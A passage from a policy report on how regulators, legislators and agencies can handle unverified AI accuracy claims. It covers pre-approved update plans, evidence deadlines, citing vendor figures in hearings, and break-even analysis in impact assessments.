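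Delay matters less if regulators approve a model's update plan along with the model. The FDA already allows this, so a company can retrain within agreed limits without applying again. Regulators could also let companies sell first and set a deadline for independent evidence. Many companies would probably meet the deadline, since most of the radiology products in both European surveys had a published paper by the second survey.

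Requiring proof before sale is most justified when mistakes are serious and hard to notice, as when a warning system misses patients or a hiring tool rejects people who never learn why. For a tool that a buyer can test in a month and easily drop, a rule against unsupported claims is probably enough.

### Citing claims in hearings and impact assessments

Legislators often hear a company's figure before anyone has tested it, from a witness nobody present can contradict. Before a hearing, committee staff can ask for the study behind each number and put it on the record. They can also describe the test instead of repeating the headline. For Microsoft's 2025 announcement, rather than "four times as accurate as doctors", they could have said that the cases were unusually hard and that the doctors were generalists working without reference books. That description would still have been true after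 the journal version came out.

When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published Upstart's figures, it accidentally lent them its authority. Agencies should reduce this risk by naming the company in the same sentence as the figure, so that anyone who quotes the sentence also quotes the source.

An impact assessment should state what share of the claimed gain must be real for the policy to pay for itself. Suppose a government expects a dropout-warning system to cost $30 million a year and, on the vendor's figures, to bring benefits of $80 million. If benefits rise in proportion to accuracy, the policy breaks even when 37.5% of the claimed gain is real. In the worked example of discounting, the buyer counted 40% of the claimed gain, so this policy would be about as likely to fall short of its costs as to cover them. The assessment should show the result at the vendor's figure, at the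 discounted figure and at zero gain. It should also name the version of the tool and the date of the claim so that officials know when to redo the calculation.
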